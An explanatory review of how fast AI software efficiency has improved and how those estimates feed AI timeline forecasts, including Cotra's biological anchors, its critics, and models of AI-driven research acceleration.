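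The results also depend on which models are included. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from major developers, their coefficients implied a shared gain of about a factor of 2 over the whole window, which is statistically hard to tell from no gain. For the larger half of those models, the implied gain was about a factor of 50. An apparent pause in software progress might therefore reflect only the choice of models.

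### How wide the range is

Ho's 2026 review collects the published estimates. Their error bars range from 1.1x to 300x per year, even after excluding some implausibly high results. Ho's best guess is 10x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, counting all training compute, including post-training. Ho says this guess might be different on another day.

The main argument for a rate of at least several times a year is that different methods all allow it. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad multiple-choice test, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. However, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho led two of the main studies and several estimates, including Scher's, depend on Epoch AI's figures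 for training compute.

Ho also questions the best guess of a 10-fold gain each year. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than training GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Better data and scale-dependent innovations could explain some of it, but Ho isn't sure they explain all of it.

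Newer data have not narrowed the range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, and by 3.5 or 10 a year for all of training. In September 2026 they still counted the growth of efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, because outsiders have had only uncertain figures for training compute since 2024.

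Estimates of hardware progress vary much less than estimates of software progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth of compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, and the estimates for AI chips and GPUs that deserve most weight lie between 1.21 and 1.49. On a logarithmic scale, the fastest of these is about twice the slowest, whereas the top of Ho's 80% interval for software is nearly six times the bottom. In the example where human-level AI needs a million times more effective compute and training compute grows fourfold a year, moving from the low end of Ho's interval to the high end shortens the wait from 6.6 years to 2.6, while moving from the lowest hardware estimate to the highest shortens it only from 6.6 to 6.0.

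## Prices, training data and gains made after pretraining

AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, but they publish what they charge per token to use it. The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Better software explains part of that fall, and researchers can estimate how much by subtracting the effects of the other causes.

### From falling prices to a software rate

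Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. They collected old token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded the models using on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems to fix). This is fairer than comparing prices per token, because a reasoning model can have a lower token price but use more tokens, so that each answer costs more.

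They then fitted the formula

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score/(1 − score)) + β₂ × t

where t is the date in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when the score stays the same, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. In the main analysis they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. For SWE-bench Verified they had only 13 data points, too few to show that prices had fallen at all.

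Prices can also fall because companies accept smaller profits. To reduce this effect, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can compete to run such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For these models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. They divided these figures by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for GPQA Diamond and 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) for AIME. Their headline figure of about 3 times a year comes from these results.

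The division by hardware progress contains a minor error. Rahman found that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but the calculation treats this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 gives about 3.5, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 gives 3.1. A more serious problem is that all these hardware figures are based on peak speed. If chips have improved at running models faster than these figures suggest, some of the remaining factor of 3 is due to hardware.

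The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues included every open-weight model, the yearly software gain fell to a factor of 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. A factor below 1 would mean that software got worse. They argue that developers of the models they had left out were often aiming for something else, such as fast responses. That is a good reason for a buyer to ignore those models, but leaving them out also favours models that happen to suit the benchmark. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Among models of all kinds, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

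Even a correct figure for running costs would not measure training efficiency. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is efficient, which makes it more expensive to train but cheaper to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. Prices could therefore fall while training became less efficient. Byrnes points out that the price study, Ho and colleagues' study of training compute and a guess by the head of Anthropic all give a three- or fourfold gain per year. He argues that the agreement is a coincidence because the three figures have different causes.

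### The rising cost of the best models

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the benchmark. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best performance costs ten times as much. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

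Some apparent progress therefore comes from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores among the models with the best combinations of price and performance improved about half as fast as they did without that adjustment. On the other two benchmarks, the slowdown was under a fifth. Allowing for cost made no difference among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, but seven is too few to settle whether the slowdown applies to the very best models.

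### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Developers also use models to write or rewrite other training material, called synthetic data, such as worked mathematics problems. Both methods can give a small model much better examples than ordinary web pages do.

DistilBERT, an early case that Ho describes, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of BERT's training compute, which looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. If ten such models were trained from one BERT, each model's share of the total would be 13% of BERT's compute, a gain of about eight-fold.

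The usual practice is to count only the student's compute. This works for estimating how much compute a small model will take for someone who already has the teacher or can buy its answers. A forecast of the compute needed for the first model at a new level of ability also has to include the compute used to train the teacher and to generate synthetic data.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen threefold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. On this account, prices would fall more slowly if the largest models stopped improving. However, Byrnes has no measurement of how much distillation has contributed to the fall.

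Differences in efficiency between companies fit this explanation but don't prove it. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft turned training compute into benchmark scores 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. DeepSeek, which is famous for its efficiency, was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. Microsoft's Phi models are small and rely heavily on synthetic data. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and high-quality datasets among the possible reasons for such differences, but their data can't separate the effects of these from those of good engineering.

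### How much progress comes from data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which was more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages and probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but nobody tests models on that knowledge.

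Spending on training data supports the same conclusion. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. The developers pay doctors and scientists to write questions and explain their reasoning, and commission copies of popular websites where models can practise using a computer. This made Millidge slightly less confident that human-level AI was close, since a system that needs experts to cover every skill in such detail seems to lack a general ability to learn. Millidge concedes that the essay offers little detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would test each combination of old and new training methods with old and new data.

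Patel and Han's retraining experiment was of this kind, and data accounted for about two-thirds of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. This supports Millidge's argument for small models, but the share could be lower for large ones. Poor text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same passages dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and material written by experts, which are central to his argument.

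Whether data counts as "better" also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, The Pile, a public dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. They suspect that much of its more varied material was little help on English multiple-choice questions. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a benchmark of programming or legal knowledge.

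Ho agrees that most software progress probably comes from data, and thinks synthetic data and distillation are the strongest part of the argument. Ho still has some doubt because studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found very fast progress. Ho's own statistical work had attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

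### Gains made after pretraining

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, often at little cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed such techniques and estimated how much more training compute an unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI later summarised the usual gain as 5-fold to 30-fold for a single technique. Some typical cases were:

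| Technique | Efficiency gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model choose | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
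| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds from comparisons in other papers. For example, on tests of facts and arithmetic, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. Multiplying the gains from different techniques would be a mistake, because each gain applies to particular tasks and nobody knew how much the techniques would achieve together. One method of training models to follow instructions improved that skill as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but gave no gain on many other language tests.

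Reasoning models brought a broader gain. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train a model to work through problems before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, used it to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

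In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from longer thinking, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about three from each. The longer thinking is expensive because it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken.

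A tenfold gain from one innovation doesn't give a yearly rate, because the rate depends on whether the gain is spread over one year (10 times a year) or five (about 1.6 times a year). To estimate a trend, researchers would need several years of figures for post-training compute, which companies don't publish. Ho and Berg could not repeat their estimate for most other developers because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models with usable data, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Gemini. The comparison within Anthropic's models assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. According to Ho, the main published rate for post-training is an informal estimate of 3 times a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

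Spending on post-training has also grown. In early 2025, companies could get huge gains by raising their spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. GPT-5, released later that year, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says this was because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Without separate figures for each stage of training, outsiders can't tell how much of the later improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger budgets.

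Some improvements can't be expressed as an efficiency gain. A model with a search engine can report this morning's news, which the same model couldn't have learned last year from any amount of extra training compute. The ability to handle images or sound is similarly hard to express this way, because a text-only model can't attempt the same tasks.

The ability to handle long inputs is a partial exception, because it is valuable but hard to express as an equivalent amount of compute. The original Transformer needed so much memory for long documents that chips spent most of their time waiting. Byrnes describes a 2019 change that made long inputs practical but worsened performance, and later changes that recovered most of the loss. Other methods adapt a model trained on short texts to handle long ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers this work very important but found no way to quantify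 it. Patel and Han could not measure it either, because they limited every model in their experiment to 2,048 tokens.

### Counting the same gain twice

The best-known estimate from inside an AI company is in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Amodei wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that deliver the same result for less money. Most are small, around 1.2-fold, but a few reach about 10-fold. Amodei cited the 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year from image classifiers, noting that it left out hardware and more efficient use of chips. Amodei guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, but didn't make clear whether that includes hardware.

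Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain per year hard to believe. Over seven years, roughly the time Amodei had worked on Transformer language models, that rate compounds to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms contributed perhaps 10-fold beyond the Transformer itself, and suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains that an outsider would attribute to hardware.

In the first, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, which the company could describe as a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But if it now has twice as many chips, it does twice as much computation as it did at the start. Multiplying by 1.5 as well would wrongly give three times as much.

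In the second example, a company buys chips that calculate faster with shorter number formats, and its researchers adjust the training method so that the lower precision does little harm. Together these changes cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.3. Price-performance figures for hardware already include the new chips' higher speed, so a forecaster who also counts the gain as software progress would estimate a total gain of 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69.

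The 16,000-fold total is probably unfair to Amodei, who said the rate had risen, though double counting is a real danger. If the rate was 1.68-fold a year until 2020, climbed steadily to 4-fold by 2023 and stayed there, the gain over the seven years to the start of 2025 is about 800-fold. If that includes hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, hardware accounts for about 10-fold and software for about 75-fold. Byrnes's own guesses, 10-fold for learning algorithms and 8-fold for data in the comparison with GPT-2, multiply to 80-fold. Byrnes allowed for a lower past rate and still put Amodei's implied total at 3,000-fold or more, so the two may disagree mainly about what the figure covers.

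The ambiguity also affects forecasts. In the earlier example, the wait for human-level AI is 5.0 years if software improves by a factor of 4 a year. If that factor already includes hardware gains of 1.4 a year, software improves by a factor of only 2.9 and the wait is 5.7 years.

### What insiders know

People inside an AI company can see the training compute for each stage, the failed runs, the mixture of data and which models learned from others. They also know which changes still help at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Outsiders testing small models can't identify these failures. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside companies.

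Companies are selective about what they disclose about how they train models and what it costs. Amodei denied rumours that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned from a larger model, which outsiders could not check, and said only that it cost "a few $10M's" to train. Those details mattered to Amodei's argument that the Chinese company DeepSeek had merely followed the usual trend when it reported training its V3 model for $6 million. Amodei reasoned that a year of progress would cut costs fourfold, and that V3 should cost half as much again because it was somewhat worse than the American models, so an eightfold saving would be normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the actual saving was fivefold and DeepSeek was behind the trend. At the 2020 rate of 1.68 times a year, the expected saving would have been only 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek would have been ahead.

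## How forecasting models use software progress

A calculation shows how much an error in the rate of software progress can change a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs 100,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. The table gives the number of years until human-level AI at four rates of software progress, which span Ho's 80% interval. In one column, training compute grows fivefold a year, a little faster than its recent trend. In the next, it grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, which is what a fixed budget would buy if chips kept improving at the rate Epoch AI measured. In the last, it doesn't grow.

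| Software progress a year | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 1.49× a year | Compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.0 | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| 3× | 4.3 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 10× | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 50× | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Moving from the slowest software rate to the fastest shortens the wait by about three years when compute grows fivefold a year, and by almost 14 years when compute is constant. The wait is log R / (log h + log s), where R is the total growth in effective compute required, h is the yearly growth factor for compute, and s is the yearly growth factor for software. A small error in log s therefore changes the wait in proportion to 1/(log h + log s)². At a software rate of 3, the same error changes the wait about six times as much with constant compute as with fivefold growth.

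Uncertainty about software therefore matters most when growth in compute slows, which may well happen. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints. The figure of 100,000 is also a guess, but at a software rate of 3, a tenfold error changes the wait by only 0.9 years in the first column and 2.1 years in the last.

### The biological anchors report

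Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast built on this kind of calculation. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford that much.

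For the first step, according to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses, called anchors, at the compute needed to "train" it. The lifetime anchor counts everything a brain computes from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. For the other four, Cotra assumed a model that does about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, then estimated how much experience it needs.

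Three of these four differ only in how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is different from the time horizon that METR measures. It is up to 17 minutes in the short version, up to 12 days in the medium version and up to 32 years in the long version. The fourth, the genome anchor, gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

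| Anchor | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight | Software halves the requirement every | Most that software can ever save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× |

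The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For the second step, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

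### One wrong parameter

Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, and by early 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI sooner than that. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), argues that Cotra got nearly all the difficult parts right and one parameter badly wrong. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended the model in 2023 to let AI speed up AI research, predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. But they assumed that software would improve by about 30% a year, while Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%, meaning that it tripled each year. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by this account it grew 10.7-fold. Software accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The comparison comes from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

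Cotra based her initial estimate of software progress on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image classifiers halved every 16 months, and on a colleague's reading of Grace's six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these times because researchers can aim directly at an image classification benchmark, whereas nobody had a transformative model to test against, and building one might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that this was the part of the report she had spent "the least time thinking about". Alexander thinks the main problem was relying on Hernandez and Brown's measurement, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and software progress looks slower on easy tasks.

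A rough calculation supports Alexander, with a complication. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. Alexander reports that using this anchor alone barely changes the model's results. That growth takes 21 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the 21-year figure implies, partly because the model slows down after 2025. If Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time, the wait would still have been 17 years. Raising the software rate to 3-fold a year and changing nothing else gives 12.5 years.

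The model limits how much software progress can reduce the compute needed. At a threefold gain each year, software reaches the medium-horizon limit of 1,000-fold in just over six years, and any further progress has to come from growth in compute. The wait is then 19 years, only slightly shorter than the original 21. To predict a much shorter wait, a forecaster in 2020 would have had to correct both the rate and the limit.

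Alexander also treats the factor of 3 as known. It matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but other analyses have found only about 1.6, and at that rate the corrected wait in this example would be 15 years instead of 11. No one can check the date of 2030 yet either. Its agreement with forecasters' views in 2026 is weak support, because many forecasters reason from the same trends.

Other inputs can matter more than software. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose entrants included superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, which moved its forecast from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about software, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although the question they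 answered covered only image classifiers. The delay came mostly from spending, which they expected to double every 8.4 years, and from chip prices, which they expected to halve every 4.1 years. They also predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure exceeded by 2023.

When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' software halving time to 2.7 years, the results barely changed. This seems to contradict the opening table, where software matters most when compute grows slowly. The explanation is probably that Cotra's model limits how much compute better software can save. Over many decades, the savings reach that limit at either rate, so reaching it sooner makes little difference.

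The report also used single values for most of these inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that this made the model overconfident. If Cotra had given the software rate a wide range, the model's probability for a date before 2030 would have been higher than 8%, and readers could have seen more easily how much the model depended on that rate.

### Was the method sound?

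Correcting one number makes sense only if the rest of the model is sound. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the rest was not sound. His main example is Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about then, which was roughly his estimate of the brain's computing speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI had not arrived.

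Yudkowsky divided the problem into three factors: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend, and ignorance of either of the others can ruin the forecast. Cotra had figures for all three, but Yudkowsky expected the first human-level AI to use some method that those figures didn't describe. He also doubted that the figures had determined her date, suggesting that a model with so many loosely known parameters could easily produce whatever answer felt natural. Her 2020 report's date of 2050 fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away.

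Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report estimates when one very expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, without assuming that today's methods will be the ones that succeed. By then somebody may well have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date works as a soft upper limit. Karnofsky had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while accepting most of the criticisms of the method. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, which he said would look impressive if transformative AI arrived anywhere near 2040, especially compared with the common view that such AI wasn't worth thinking about.

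This defence supports the method better than the date. If software improves faster than expected, an upper limit still holds but a median is too late, and Cotra had recommended reading the result as "a rough central estimate". Cotra did say that the model probably gave too much weight to very early dates, because developers would face obstacles other than compute, and too little to late ones.

Since 2021, AI has improved more in the way Cotra expected than in the way Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky mostly expected GPT-style models to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Alexander finds that progress has stayed fairly smooth, apart from a change of pace when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. But Yudkowsky looks closer on the date. He reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to succeed,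 researchers would find something better first. The parameter that failed was one of two that he had said nobody could graph.

### When AI does the research

In Cotra's model, software improves at a rate set in advance. In newer models, AI does some of the research, so better software helps produce still better software. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI works out under what conditions this loop could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers.

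Tadepalli finds two conditions that must both hold. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold up everything else. The amount of research AI does with each unit of compute must also grow quickly enough, because otherwise automation only spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. Both must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

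The test for efficiency is a ratio:

returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

where both are continuous yearly rates. Above 1, each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, and progress can speed up. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, and research staff at 0.86, or 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07, so a fall of under 7% would put it below the threshold. The corresponding ratio for taking over tasks, which Tadepalli estimates from METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks, is much more comfortable at 3.45.

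To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency grew too slowly. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, the other five inputs together for 24%, and the way the inputs combine for the rest. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

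The outcome depends so heavily on this rate because published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of about 2.4-fold a year. Of the four estimates Tadepalli combined, three are just above it, at 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold, and the fourth is far below it, at 1.09-fold. Using Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year instead would give a ratio of 2.7, while the 57% a year that Patel and Han found by retraining small models would give 0.5. But these two figures are for the compute needed for training, and the loop depends on the compute needed to run AI researchers, so Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on the prices of running models.

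The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, the usual name for such an acceleration. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and AI never takes over every task in it.

Cunningham and colleagues approached the same problem by estimating how much AI already helps with AI research. In their model, progress sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes that research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, they put the current figure at about 9% and think it is rising. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered a later stage, fully automated research, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9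 for a ratio like Tadepalli's. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months.

### Software progress without more compute

The evidence that some innovations save more compute at larger scales is a problem for all models that hold compute fixed. Their rates of software progress come mostly from years when training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If part of the measured gain came from that growth, that part would disappear when the growth stopped.

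Suppose that measured software progress is 3 times a year while training compute grows fivefold, and that the efficiency gain again rises with the cube root of compute. Compute growth then accounts for a factor of 5^(1/3), or 1.71, of the software progress, and only the remaining factor of 3/1.71, or 1.75, comes from anything new. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, larger runs keep supplying the factor of 1.71, so the wait in the opening example stays at 4.3 years, as long as effective compute is measured against the older method. If compute stops growing, that factor disappears, and the wait is 20.5 years instead of the 10.5 years it would be if software progress continued at 3 times a year.

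Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI found no model of automated research that explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. The usual models attribute this progress to research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments, so they probably overstate what research effort can achieve by itself. Tadepalli's lowest estimate, a factor of 1.09 a year, does leave out gains that depend on scale, but it gets only a sixth of the weight. On its own, it would give a ratio of 0.1. Ho also thinks many of these models use too low a rate of software progress, a factor of 3 a year instead of 10, which would make them understate the returns to research. It isn't clear which error is larger.

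New kinds of innovation might avoid the problem. For example, a developer with a large but fixed compute budget could have gained a great deal by switching from an LSTM to a Transformer. A new method with a similarly steep scaling curve could bring similar gains at today's much larger budgets. Researchers might also find many improvements that help equally at every scale, or keep improving the data. The gains Patel and Han measured came mainly from data. They compared old and new software at the same small scales, so larger training runs can't explain those gains.

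Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, because human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already. Millions of automated researchers might do better, but they would still have to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues report mixed evidence on how much computing power that would take. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. But a fixed stock of chips might be enough if researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments, as they already can in some cases.

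Ho considers an explosion less likely than before the review, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That would close the 100,000-fold gap in the opening example even if compute didn't grow.

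## Asking researchers how far the field has come

Forecasting models like Cotra's need an estimate of how far AI still has to go, which benchmarks and training runs don't provide. Pollsters have asked AI researchers since the 1970s when human-level AI will arrive. In 2012, Robin Hanson began asking researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. The answers reflect the combined effect of better chips, algorithms and data, so they can't isolate software progress. But they cover abilities that had no long-running contest or agreed score, such as reasoning by analogy.

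### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and returned in 2012 to present a paper at UAI, a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked specialists he met at talks and workshops the same question, about 15 people in all. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because redefining a field around its successes makes it seem to have come further than it has.

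The last column of the table extrapolates from each answer by assuming a constant rate of progress. A field that covers a fraction f of the distance in T years needs T/f years in total, so it has T/f − T more years to go.

| Asked | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
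| 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median wait implied by his survey at 372 years from 2020. If a researcher answered in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate, leaving 380 years from 2012, or 372 from 2020.

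No respondent in 2012 said progress was accelerating, and only one had by the end of 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). By 2017, four respondents had said progress was speeding up, three that it was holding steady and two that it was slowing down. Three of the four who reported acceleration answered in 2015 or 2016, and said it had begun within the past five years or less. This fits the spread of neural networks after AlexNet appeared in 2012, the year Hanson started asking.

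### A tenfold gap between two surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question. Each respondent named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked there, and estimated how much of the distance to human ability the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts extrapolated from 107 answers in the same way, and the median wait was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Of the respondents, 67% said progress was accelerating.

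The length of the respondents' careers probably explains a good part of the gap. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience implied a median wait of 142 years, compared with 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience. Comparing Hanson's respondents with only those eight removes more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but eight people is a very small sample.

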